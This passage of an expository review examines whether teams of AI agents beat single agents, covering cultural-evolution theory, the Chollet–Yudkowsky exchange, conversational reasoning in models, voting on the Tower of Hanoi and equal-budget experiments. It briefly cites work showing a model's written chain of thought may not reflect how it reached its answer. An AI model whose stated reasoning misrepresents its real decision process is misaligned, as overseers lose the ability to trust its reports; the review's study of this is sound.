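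In later evidence, the link between population size and tools depends on how people get their food. In the 40 small-scale food-producing societies sampled in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% in the number of parts. Among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running out of food predicts tool use better than population size does. The proposed explanation in *Tool use as adaptation* is that specialised tools protect people when a source of food fails. Collard and colleagues, quoted in *Expanding the causal menu*, reported that more than two-thirds of all tests of the population-size hypothesis failed to support it. Even where larger populations do have more elaborate tools, better tools may have allowed the population to grow.

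An experiment avoids that ambiguity. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, had 543 students build paper planes in chains of eight generations. Each student studied the planes of one, two or four predecessors before building their own. Larger groups started with better planes and a wider variety of them, as the theory predicts, but flight distance reliably improved only in the chains with one predecessor, where it rose by 1.21 metres. Students who had more planes to study copied them less accurately, possibly because they could not keep them all in mind.

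Fay and colleagues also had some students build eight planes in a row without seeing anyone else's. These students improved by 1.38 metres, about as much as a chain of eight people who each built one. Fay and colleagues advise caution about the comparison because the solitary builders got more practice. But a single agent given a group's whole budget also gets more practice, so this is fairly close to an equal-budget test. The best of the groups only matched the solitary builders.

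How much of the theory applies to AI depends on which mechanism explains the effect of population size. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size* describes two ways a large population helps. It contains more people who might invent something, and it is less likely to lose a tool, because more people know how to make it. The second benefit hardly matters for software agents, which can copy a program or a written procedure without loss, so α is practically zero for anything they can store in a file. More agents still means more attempts at invention, but a single agent could also make those attempts one after another.

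### Chimpanzees and the quality of members

Some writers think that numbers could fully make up for a lack of individual ability. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026), which looks for truth-seeking in debates between language models, claims that enough ordinary agents could in theory match a lone "super-agent" with perfect knowledge. Chimpanzees are the usual counterexample. They live in groups and learn from each other, yet no number of them has ever done what a human can. If organisation and numbers could replace individual ability, it is hard to see why chimpanzees have never begun to accumulate technology. By analogy, a million copies of a weak model might still fall far short of a strong one.

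Yudkowsky repeatedly discusses chimpanzees in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He also infers from the growth of our ancestors' brains over the last few million years that the returns on a larger brain were rising. That would mean the human leap came partly from improvements in individuals, contrary to the history that Evans and colleagues tell.

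The comparison is less fair to groups than it looks. One human cannot build a rocket either, and a human who grew up without other people might not even learn to speak, so the proper comparison is between a human society and a chimpanzee society. Something must still explain why humans have a civilisation and chimpanzees do not, and differences between individual brains are the obvious candidate.

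Henrich's formula suggests how ability and population size could both matter. If α is 20 times β instead of seven times, because the learners are worse at copying, the population needed for skills to accumulate rises from about 600 to about 270 million. These ratios are illustrations, not measurements of either species. A large enough population could in principle still make up for poor copying, but a species of poor learners would never reach that size in practice.

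For AI agents, the equivalent of copying is the ability to use what another agent has found. A model has to be able to follow another agent's proof to gain anything from it, and can build on the proof if it also notices a gap. Weak language models have an advantage over chimpanzees here because they read the same language as strong models and have learned from much of the same text. Still, the chimpanzee argument casts doubt on the idea that any system, however weak, becomes powerful in large enough numbers.

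### Chollet and Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky was replying to "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", an essay by François Chollet, who created the machine learning library Keras. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes Chollet's summary, which says that human intelligence lies largely outside the brain, in civilisation, and that the environment now limits it. Chollet pointed out that people with exceptional IQs do not take over the world or solve problems in proportion to their gifts. He argued that no individual could build an AI smarter than a human, but that civilisation might, through the work of countless people using books, computers and mathematics. He concluded that a single AI, like a single person, could not build an AI smarter than itself.

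Yudkowsky answered that the differences between humans are tiny compared with the possible differences between minds, so the careers of geniuses are poor evidence about a machine with a much larger or faster brain. He also cited the Go program AlphaGo Zero as evidence that a single system can sometimes surpass the knowledge of a whole civilisation. People had built up their knowledge of Go over a vast number of recorded games, and masters had passed it on to their students. AlphaGo Zero taught itself the game from scratch and within three days played far better than any human.

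Go is an unusually favourable case, though. Its rules are a perfect simulator and verifier, so the program could play millions of games and always determine who had won. A system learning how a new drug affects people has to wait for a trial. Yudkowsky grants that some experience is always necessary but denies that this shows a large amount is needed. He seems to be right on that narrower point, since Chollet's argument gives no way to estimate the amount.

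Yudkowsky also cited Kasparov's game against the world. He argued that one brain beat thousands because people combine badly, and he presumed that the narrow bandwidth of human speech was to blame. The result is a good reason to doubt that human groups come close to the sum of their members. But if slow speech is what holds them back, AI groups might do considerably better, because agents can send each other whole files and read them in seconds, and a copy can start with everything the original had in its context.

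Chollet wrote that believers in an intelligence explosion equate intelligence with the problem-solving ability of individual agents. Yudkowsky replied that he did not see what the word "individual" added. He cares little whether a system consists of one agent or a hundred, as long as it behaves from the outside like something coherent with a goal. He therefore disagrees with Evans and colleagues less about the number of minds than about whether they would pursue the same goal. Evans and colleagues picture a society full of conflict, in which those with power check one another.

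All of these arguments rely on analogies with humans or other animals, and the network scientist Petter Holme thinks researchers should stop building on such analogies. In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026), he responds to Evans and colleagues that societies produce collective stupidity as well as collective intelligence. The two might now be roughly in balance, in which case agents that learned from human knowledge would hit the same limits as the people who produced it. Holme admits that he is using the analogy himself and does not claim to know which account is right. He adds that AI may soon stop resembling human society, because companies will optimise it for other purposes, and that people who promise a breakthrough often have an interest in it. The paper planes are a small example of a group whose size hurt its performance, but Holme offers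 no way to measure the overall balance. Following his advice to find out before going further requires evidence from AI systems themselves.

### Conversation inside a single model

Evans and colleagues do offer one piece of evidence of this kind, from reasoning models. These are language models that have learned, through rewards for correct answers, to write out a long chain of thought before they reply. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue that these models reason well because their chains of thought work like a conversation between people with different views. Evans and Agüera y Arcas also co-wrote the study.

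The study compared the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B with ordinary models from the same families on 8,262 problems, from logic and mathematics to graduate-level science. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted how often the resulting text contained a question followed by an answer, a shift of perspective, a conflict between perspectives, or a reconciliation. After adjustment for length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was about 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart's to contain a question with an answer, and 21 points more likely to contain a shift of perspective. For QwQ-32B, the differences were 46 and 38 points. DeepSeek-R1 also showed more of these behaviours on harder problems.

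The definitions are broad, however. A remark such as "Wait, that can't be right" counts as a conflict of perspectives, although anyone who finds a mistake in their own arithmetic might think the same thing. Gemini also divided the text among imagined speakers. In one chemistry problem, it identified five, including a sceptic who rechecked assumptions and someone who recalled similar reactions. Kim and colleagues tested this method on 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed, and Gemini's estimates of the number of speakers correlated at 0.86 with the true numbers. This shows that Gemini can tell real speakers apart. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test does not show that Gemini would find only one when a single person argues with themself.

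To test whether the conversational style improves the answers, Kim and colleagues intervened in a smaller, 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many with a recognisable meaning. They picked a feature that is active on words like "Oh!" that express surprise in conversation, and strengthened or weakened it while the model played Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, if the numbers are 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target is 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

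Strengthening the feature raised the model's accuracy on 1,024 of these puzzles from 27.1% to 54.8%, and weakening it lowered accuracy to 23.8%. When the feature was stronger, the model showed all four conversational behaviours more often, and it also more often checked results, went back to try another approach, and set intermediate goals. This is causal evidence that something associated with the feature helps, but weaker evidence that conversation is what helps. Strengthening a randomly chosen conversational feature improved accuracy by only about four percentage points more than strengthening a random feature of another kind, so most of the nearly 28-point gain seems specific to the feature the team selected. That feature makes the model write "Oh!", and it may help mainly by making the model stop and check its work.

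Kim and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, to play Countdown, rewarding correct answers and the right format. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and questions and self-contradictions became more frequent in the model's reasoning, though neither was rewarded. They then trained some models on example dialogues and others on monologues about the same problems, all with correct answers, before the reward training. After 40 steps of reward training, the models given dialogues reached about 38% accuracy and those given monologues 28%. The gap was larger for another small model, Llama-3.2-3B, at 40% against 18% after 150 steps. However, a Qwen model that had seen no example dialogues eventually caught up with the one that had.

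The dialogues probably differed from the monologues in more than the number of voices. In the sample monologue that Kim and colleagues print, the reasoning goes straight to the solution, whereas speakers in a dialogue can suggest ideas and reject them. The models may have learned from the dialogues that it is useful to doubt a first attempt, which a single voice can also do.

Extra computation could also explain the gains. *Position: Introspective Experience from Conversational Environments* (2026) defends the importance of conversation but treats this as a credible opposing view. A model that writes more performs more computation before it answers, whatever form the writing takes. In Countdown, it can also try more combinations and check each with simple arithmetic. Kim and colleagues adjust for length when they count conversational behaviours, but the accuracies of 27.1% and 54.8% are not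 adjusted for length. If the stronger feature also made the model write more, some of the improvement may have come from additional attempts.

A written debate may not record how the model reached its answer. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) describes cases in which researchers could read a model's eventual answer from its internal activity while it was still writing as if undecided. When a chain of thought contains an argument between a sceptic and an enthusiast, part of that argument could therefore have no effect on the answer. The steering experiment makes it unlikely that the whole argument has no effect, at least in that model and on that game.

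Reasoning models question and correct themselves much more than ordinary models do, and encouraging this can make small models more accurate. On present evidence, "society" is a description of this behavior. Kim and colleagues take no position on whether the text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion. Evans and colleagues are less cautious and write of a society of thought that debates inside every reasoning model, though the study compared only two such models with their ordinary counterparts.

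The description also supports their argument less than they suppose. If one model can contain a society, social intelligence does not require many systems. A developer could build a single very capable machine that gets the benefits of debate internally, with one set of goals and no delays from passing messages between agents. I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine might work this way. Separate models could still have an advantage, since the voices in a single chain of thought all come from the same weights and probably share the same blind spots. But separate models often share blind spots too, as shown by the panel of nine models that was worth about two independent voters.

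### What would count as evidence

A better version of the training experiment would compare dialogues with monologues in which a single voice makes and corrects the same mistakes. If the dialogues still produced better models, the conversational form would explain some of the improvement. Another test would use models that reason without words. The position paper mentions one such method, Coconut, in which a model feeds its internal state back to itself instead of turning it into text. If these models matched conversational ones on hard problems with the same amount of computation, conversation would seem to be a convenient but unnecessary way to organise reasoning.

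With AI groups, researchers can change the members while keeping the organisation fixed, or the reverse, which the historical record does not allow. If Evans and colleagues are right, organising the same models better should often improve performance more than using a better model in the same organisation, and a single agent with the group's budget should not be able to match the group. It would count against their view if each new generation of models, working alone, regularly outperformed the best-organised teams of the previous generation at the same cost.

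These tests are useful only if the claim allows some things to count as not social. AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, which a determined defender of the claim could call an interaction between two players. Kim and colleagues cite theorists who regard a person's private thoughts as an internalised conversation. If both count as social, then so does any machine that checks its own work, and nobody could use the claim to decide whether to watch for one powerful system or many weak ones.

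## Experiments in which several models solve what one cannot

Taken most literally, the claim about weak agents is that a group can succeed at a task that every member fails alone. Several experiments since 2025 come close to showing this. But in the best-known one, people had worked out how to solve the problem before any model started, and most of the others needed a verifier to pick out the successes.

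### A million moves without a mistake

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Each added disk roughly doubles the length of the shortest solution, which is 1,023 moves for ten disks and 1,048,575 for twenty. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), from the IT company Cognizant, recounts that researchers at Apple found leading reasoning models failed completely beyond about eight disks. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Cognizant, then got a small, cheap model, gpt-4.1-mini, to make every move of the 20-disk solution correctly.

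The model gets roughly one move in a thousand wrong, so working alone, its probability of getting through a million moves without a mistake would be less than one in 10⁴⁵⁵. It would probably do even worse if it wrote the whole solution as one long answer, because models become less reliable as the text they have to take into account grows.

The successful system had three parts:

1. Each agent makes a single move. Its prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It replies with its move and the new position, which go into the next agent's prompt.
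2. Several agents answer the same question, and software counts identical answers. It keeps asking until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
3. The software throws away any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asks again.

If a right answer with probability p competes against a single wrong one, and the winner needs a lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability

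pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If one answer in a thousand is wrong, requiring a lead of three votes leaves about one wrong decision in a billion, and the whole run succeeds about 99.9% of the time. With a lead of two, it would have had a 35% chance of success. A lead of four would be enough for a task a thousand times as long.

The theory assumes that errors are independent, and they mostly were. But move 10,241 took 18 votes to settle because several answers mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one. The third part of the system was meant partly to prevent such shared errors. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, often because the model had become confused early on and then reasoned in circles. When Meyerson and colleagues kept those long answers and repaired faulty formatting, the first two answers were both wrong on many more moves than independent errors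 would produce.

The run took more than three million calls to the model. The shortest answers in the first round were 256 tokens long, so the total must have been around 800 million tokens or more. Giving each agent more moves at a time would have cost more, because an answer is useful only if every move in it is right. The paper's formulas imply that with 10,000 moves at a time, the expected cost would have been more than ten thousand times higher.

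### What the prompt already contained

Every agent's prompt included a complete method for solving the puzzle. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the agent was to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it was to make the only legal move that left the smallest disk in place. Following these two rules solves the puzzle without any planning, so the agents only had to read a position and apply a rule to it.

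Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight, which means coming up with a plan, from execution, which means following it, and say they tested execution. They add that models usually suggest the same strategy when they aren't given one, so providing it may not have helped much. But the puzzle is convenient in other ways, because it is already divided into steps, its entire state fits on one line, and each step has exactly one right answer, which lets software count the votes.

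A model that can run code could also solve the puzzle with a short program. Meyerson and colleagues reply that they wanted to test how far one can chain calls to a language model, not to find the solution itself. That is a fair reason to choose the puzzle, but it weakens their claim that the result shows a "multi-agent advantage", meaning a solution to a problem that no single agent can solve. Their agents are also single calls to one model, without tools. One agent that cleared its context after each move and asked itself the same question several times would be the same system.

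The group therefore passes the best-member test easily. On the equal-budget test, it beats a single model that uses the budget for repeated attempts at the whole puzzle, but only ties with one that may clear its context and vote. It passes the strongest-system test against 2025 models without tools, but fails it against any model that can write and run the program. The group did not need a verifier, although the format check caught some mistakes by rejecting positions in which a disk was missing or appeared twice.

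In a smaller experiment, the same team let the models choose how to break up the problem. Agents based on gpt-4.1-mini split a multiplication problem into two simpler ones, voted on the best split, split the parts again, and voted on how to combine the results. With enough votes, they solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers, more than the model solved alone. This is better evidence that a group can work out for itself how to break up a problem, but schools teach this method for multiplication, and it was surely in the models' training data. Cognizant describes planning as unfinished work.

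### Different models in one search

All the agents in the Hanoi experiment were copies of one model, but the company Sakana AI has combined different models. It did this with AB-MCTS, a search algorithm introduced in *Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue and colleagues, 2025), and tested the combination on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a transformation, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new case.

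The models write their proposed rule as a computer program, which is scored by the number of examples it gets right. At each step, the algorithm chooses whether to generate a new program or improve an existing one, and then which model to use. It estimates how promising each option is from the results so far and chooses partly at random, so that it favours what has worked but still tries other options.

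Sakana AI's *Inference-Time Scaling and Collective Intelligence for Frontier AI* reports results on 120 puzzles, with up to 250 model calls per puzzle. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 23% of them through independent attempts and 27.5% with a search algorithm. A group of o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's R1-0528 solved just over 30%. The search algorithm added about five puzzles to o4-mini's score, and the two extra models added about four more.

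The group solved some puzzles that each model had failed to solve alone. In one case, o4-mini wrote an incorrect program, which DeepSeek's model and Gemini each used as a hint to find the right answer. Hong and Page described this kind of gain, in which one problem solver continues from where another got stuck. But a model that fails within 250 calls may succeed with more, so a single model might have been able to solve the puzzle.

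The percentages count a puzzle as solved if any attempt was right. The benchmark normally allows only two answers per puzzle, and when a simple rule chose two of the group's programs, the score fell to 19.2%. The examples in each puzzle are an imperfect verifier, because a program can fit all of them and still be wrong about the new case.

On these figures, the group passes the best-member test. It also passes the equal-budget test by a few puzzles if the budget is measured in calls, although calls to different models differ in cost. Its members were among the best models of the time, so the result provides little evidence about weak models. Sakana AI has since turned the approach into a product, *Sakana Fugu*, a language model trained to call other models, including copies of itself.

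### Small models against larger ones

By 2024, researchers were testing how much a model could gain from repeated attempts. *More Agents Is All You Need* took many answers from one model and chose the final one by majority vote. *Large Language Monkeys* measured how the share of problems solved at least once grows with the number of attempts, and found that repetition helps most when an automatic verifier can pick out the right answer. Snell and colleagues found, also in 2024, that extra computation could let a smaller model beat a larger one.

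Later work found that the gains level off. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, ran an open model with 27 billion parameters about a hundred times on each of 12 long tasks. (Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and their count is a rough measure of its size.) The first 20 runs produced between 60% and 94% of the total improvement. More recent studies have therefore let small models build on each other's work.

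*Diversity over Scale* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested a group of five models from different companies, each with 8 to 12 billion parameters. In each of 200 rounds, all five received the best program so far, notes from the model that wrote it, and a list of recent crashes. Each model then wrote a new version, and a scorer ran all five versions and kept the best if it improved on the old one. For comparison, each of the five also worked alone for 200 rounds, as did two larger models.

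One of the tasks was to speed up a program on a simulated chip, measured in clock cycles. The others were 22 machine learning competitions. Nananukul and Kejriwal obtained these results, in which "error removed" is the improvement over a common starting program:

| Who wrote the programs | Error removed in competitions | Cost per competition | Cycles removed, minimal feedback | Cycles removed, detailed feedback |
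|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group of five small models | 38.1% | $1.42 | 11.1% | 8.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 27.6% | $0.41 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 13.7% | $0.25 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.3% | $0.39 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 7.8% | $0.39 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.5% | $0.24 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.4% | $0.58 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 41.4% | $1.90 | 30.5% | 0.0% |

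The chip task fits the literal claim that several models can solve what one cannot better than any other result in this section. The best small model working alone saved ten cycles out of 147,734, while the group saved more than 12,000 with either kind of feedback. The group wrote five times as many programs as each lone model, but the five lone models together wrote just as many, and none saved more than ten cycles. Nobody gave a single small model all 1,000 attempts, so it is unknown whether one could match the group on an equal budget. Each condition was also run only once. The group beat both larger models with detailed feedback, but the largest model beat the group by a wide margin with minimal feedback.

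The competitions show that a model that is useless alone can still matter in a group. In one, the task was to identify plants from leaf measurements. Working alone, Ministral ended up with a worse program than it started with. In the group, it made the largest single improvement at round 18, by replacing another model's method with a better one, and made another large improvement at round 154. The other models tuned the result, and the final program beat those that all seven models produced alone, including the 122-billion-parameter model's.

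Over all the competitions, though, the group did not clearly pass the best-member test. It beat Qwen 3.5 9B in 13 of 20, which could easily be chance. It beat the 70-billion-parameter model in 19 of 21 and the 122-billion-parameter model in only 5 of 21, but neither was the strongest system available. The group won medals in 4 of the 22 competitions (18%), while the best agents built on frontier models have won medals in up to 80%. The comparison is unfair to the small models because those agents had 12 to 24 hours per competition and far more computing power, but on this evidence the group fails the strongest-system test.

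Wang and colleagues also gave their small model a much larger budget and compared it with a model closer to the frontier. Ten copies of Qwen3.8-27B worked on a task for 12 hours and shared their findings on a common forum. Ten such teams worked separately, and a scorer selected the best result. The largest gain came on a formal mathematics task, where a single agent averaged 3.5 points out of 100. The best of a hundred lone agents scored 19.0, and the best of ten teams scored 54.8.

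The expensive competitor was a single agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. A team of ten small models cost about as much as one or two of these agents. When both sides could spend the price of five agents, the small teams won on four of the eight tasks that allowed a comparison. On the mathematics task, one GPT-5.6-sol agent beat one team, but eight teams reached 52.0 points, while five agents reached 47.9 for the same money. Wang and colleagues explain that GPT-5.6-sol does consistently well, so its best run is not much better than its average one. The small teams vary more and gain more from repetition.

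This is the best evidence here that weaker models can match a much stronger one at equal cost. The teams passed the best-member test and, on 10 of the 12 tasks, beat the same number of agents working separately. They passed the strongest-system test only in part, because they won half of the comparisons and OpenAI had released stronger models by the time the study appeared. A team of GPT-5.6-sol agents might also have beaten them. Every task had a scorer that the agents could use while working, and Wang and colleagues note that without one, choosing the best team would be a problem in itself.

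### Teams that do worse than a member

Without a scorer, groups often fail the best-member test. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) studied self-organising teams of language models in which one member knew more than the others. The teams did between 6.3% and 41.1% worse than their expert, even when they knew who the expert was. They tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's, and larger teams did this more. Compromising also made the teams harder to mislead, because it reduced the influence of a single malicious member.

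On open-ended tasks in *When Agents Disagree* (2026), majority votes of a diverse team did no better than chance, with a win rate of 49.6%. When a judge chose among the answers instead, larger teams did better, though each additional member helped less than the one before.

Weaker models may gain more from teamwork than strong ones. *TeamBench* (2026) compares 13 models working alone with teams in which copies of the same model take different roles. The share of tasks completed rose by 20.0 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by 16.7 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest of the 13, it rose by only 2.2 points, from 35.6% to 37.8%. GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemma 4 31B, which also did comparatively well alone, lost 4.4 and 5.6 points. A likely reason is that separate roles help a model that cannot plan the whole task, but give a model that can plan it more opportunities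 to fail. Teamwork narrowed Opus's lead over some models, but Opus still did best when every model worked in a team.

Assigning roles can also hurt performance. When Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with an orchestrator, the teams did worse on all three tasks than agents working independently. The workers had to wait for the orchestrator and could learn of each other's discoveries only through it.

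There is no agreed best size for a team. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) tested teams of one, three, five and seven agents on research tasks. Larger teams generally did better, but three copies of Qwen3-32B beat five, and five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 overtook seven after about the fifth task. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* proposes a small trial run to estimate how much independent evidence each further agent would add, which would at least show when adding agents no longer helps.

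In Wang and colleagues' study, a single team of 100 agents did worse than a team of 64 on all four tasks where they tried both, though they ran each only a few times. Copying may be part of the reason. In one team of ten, six of eight agents resubmitted another member's new best solution within ten minutes. Such copying spreads a discovery quickly, but in a large team it can leave a hundred agents refining the same idea.

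## Experiments that give one agent the same budget as the group

A group of agents usually uses more computation than one agent, so when the group does better, the reason may be the extra computation rather than the cooperation. Suppose five agents answer a question, read each other's answers and then answer again. They make ten calls to a model where a single agent makes one, and they have more to read. This debate uses as many tokens as 20 separate answers if the question is as long as an answer, according to a formula from Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's *PACE* (2026).

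A fair experiment lets the single model spend the same amount, either on longer reasoning or on many answers and a vote. The group's gain over a single answer then has two parts:

group − one answer = (group − best result without communication on the same budget) + (best result without communication on the same budget − one answer)

Only the first bracket measures what cooperation added. Nobody knows the best possible result without communication, so experimenters use a stand-in such as a majority vote. If the stand-in does as well as the group on a smaller budget, cooperation has added nothing. Experimenters can show that cooperation helped only if the group beats a stand-in with at least the same budget.

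### Debate against plain voting

Choi and colleagues tested debates of this kind in 2025 on 14 combinations of models and benchmarks, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives the averages. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a majority vote on five agents' answers before they debated was right 74.7% of the time, and the five agents were right 71.5% of the time after debating. Voting therefore accounted for all of the improvement over a single answer, while the debate used more computation and lowered accuracy by about three points.

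A simple model shows how discussion can make a group worse. Suppose that in each round, a wrong agent becomes right with probability a, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability b. If a share p of the agents is right before the round, that share changes by

(1 − p)a − pb

which is negative once p exceeds a/(a + b). If a is 20% and b is 10%, the turning point is two thirds. A group with 40% of its members right improves to 48%, but one with 80% right falls to 76%, even though each wrong agent is twice as likely to change its mind as each right one. The model is crude, since real agents are probably more likely to give in when everyone else disagrees with them.

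When all the agents have read only the same question, their messages can't contain evidence that wasn't in it. Discussion may still help, because a model misses things on its first attempt. But a single model that thinks for longer or tries again has the same chance to find them.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also reviewed nine published studies. A group beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these it was no longer ahead when the single model could answer several times. Against baselines that used repeated answers or a matched budget, groups were 4.2 percentage points behind on average. They were behind on average in eight of the studies and ahead in one.

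Voting is harder to use when an agent has to search the web or repair a program, and correlated errors limit the gain from more votes. The results on debate therefore don't show whether groups do better than a single agent at longer tasks that require tools.

### Five ways to arrange the same model

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, tested this with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from small ones such as GPT-5 nano to GPT-5. They compared five arrangements:

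- A single agent works alone.
- Three independent agents work separately, and an aggregator joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.
- In a centralised group, an orchestrator assigns work to three agents and checks what they return, for up to five rounds.
- In a decentralised group, three agents debate for three rounds.
- In a hybrid group, an orchestrator directs the agents, who can also send each other messages.

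Each arrangement had the same prompts and tools, and was meant to have the same computing budget. With six benchmarks, this made 260 configurations, as one model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks. The preprint, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), gives these average success rates in its revised version:

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Best group | Worst group |
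|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Questions for a junior financial analyst | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | about 55% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across many web pages | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | about 21% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (centralised) |
| Workbench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | about 56% (independent) |
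| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
| PlanCraft | Making items in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |

Kim and colleagues found that the groups' performance relative to the single agent ranged from +80.8% on Finance-Agent to −70.0% on PlanCraft. The average change over all benchmarks and groups was −0.3%.

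The finance questions divide well into parts that separate agents can work on. A single agent searched for news, moved on to company filings and covered neither in much depth. In a centralised group, one agent followed regulatory news, another read filings, a third assessed the effect on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. The experiment therefore tested a team close to the one that Tomašev and colleagues imagined in their financial-report example, which had no test results.

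PlanCraft tasks are short sequences of steps, each depending on the one before. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite to the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centralised group assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to do the crafting, although only the third agent's work was necessary.

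When Kim and Liu (2026) summarised the experiment for Google in January, it covered 180 configurations on the first four benchmarks, and they presented the results as the first quantitative scaling principles for AI agent systems. The published article adds the two programming benchmarks and describes its main result as a practical selection rule, not a universal principle. On the first four benchmarks, the overhead of running a group hurt performance more when a task involved many tools, but this pattern is no longer statistically significant with all six.

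### Was the budget really equal?

According to the preprint, all systems used an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, and Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of steps. Other figures in the preprint are hard to reconcile with this. A single agent could take at most ten steps, while three debating agents could take 27 (three each in each of three rounds) and the three workers in a centralised group could take 45. On average, a single agent took 7.2 turns, a centralised group 27.7 and a hybrid group 44.3.

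Single agents and centralised groups also had almost the same overall success rate, 46.6% and 46.3%, but the single agents had about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens. The centralised groups must therefore have used about three times as many tokens.

The groups' larger budget makes their losses more convincing. On PlanCraft, they did much worse than a single agent while probably using a larger budget. The gain on Finance-Agent is harder to interpret because some of it may have come from the extra steps. A single agent with 45 steps might have read the news and filings as thoroughly as three agents did. Finance-Agent therefore shows that a group can easily pass the best-member test on a divisible task, but it is weaker evidence that a group can pass the equal-budget test.

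### Errors with and without a coordinator

Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 times for debating agents, 5.1 for hybrid groups and 4.4 for centralised ones. These figures are estimates, based on the tokens in each run's log, of how much extra work errors caused, not of how many more answers were wrong. Independent agents failed 63% of tasks and single agents about 53%, so independent agents failed about 1.2 times as often.

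More specific figures suggest that a coordinator does catch mistakes. Independent agents lost track of something they had already established in 24.1% of cases, which is within the range of 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. With a coordinator, the rate fell to 8.3%. The rate of self-contradiction fell to 9.1%, from between 12.3% and 18.7%. But the aggregator for the independent agents only joined their outputs together, without taking a vote. Their poor results are therefore evidence against combining work without checking it, but little evidence about repeated attempts with a good way to choose between them.

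### The 45% threshold

The most widely cited result is that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. Kim and colleagues derived this from a statistical model of all 260 configurations. In standardised units, more agents raise performance by 0.040 when the single agent's success rate is average, and this benefit shrinks by 0.236 for each standard deviation the single agent's rate is above average. The benefit therefore reaches zero at 0.040/0.236, or 0.17 standard deviations above average, which is a success rate of about 45%.

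The 45% threshold correctly predicted whether the best group would beat the single agent in 15 of the 16 combinations of models and programming benchmarks used to check it. The benchmark averages above also fit the threshold fairly well. The best group won on all three benchmarks where single agents scored below 45%, and lost on two of the three where single agents scored higher.

How much a group gains over a single agent seems to depend more on how well the task can be divided than on how often one agent succeeds at it. Single agents did almost equally well on Finance-Agent and Terminal-Bench, but the best group gained 28 percentage points on Finance-Agent and less than one on Terminal-Bench.

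The 45% figure is also less precise than it looks. The 0.040 estimate has a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true turning point could be well above or below 45%. The −0.236 estimate is no longer significant after correcting for the fact that results on the same benchmark tend to be similar. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, point out that the statistical model explains a system's performance, not its gain over a single agent.

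If a single agent scores too low by chance on a small set of tasks, the group's gain over it will look too large. Low single-agent scores would then go together with large gains even if the true benefit were the same everywhere. The check on 16 combinations used only 20 tasks for each, so individual scores were uncertain by about plus or minus 20 percentage points.

Yang and Shi tested the threshold on customer service, where an agent talks to a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telecom company. In about 7,950 conversations, they compared a single agent with a centralised group made up of an orchestrator, a database agent and a policy adviser. They limited the number of tokens the group could write, based on how many the single agent had written. In the main analysis, the group scored 28 percentage points lower than the single agent on average. In the two cases where the threshold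 predicted a gain, the group scored 13 and 22 points lower. With no limit on tokens, the group at best matched the single agent's score while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

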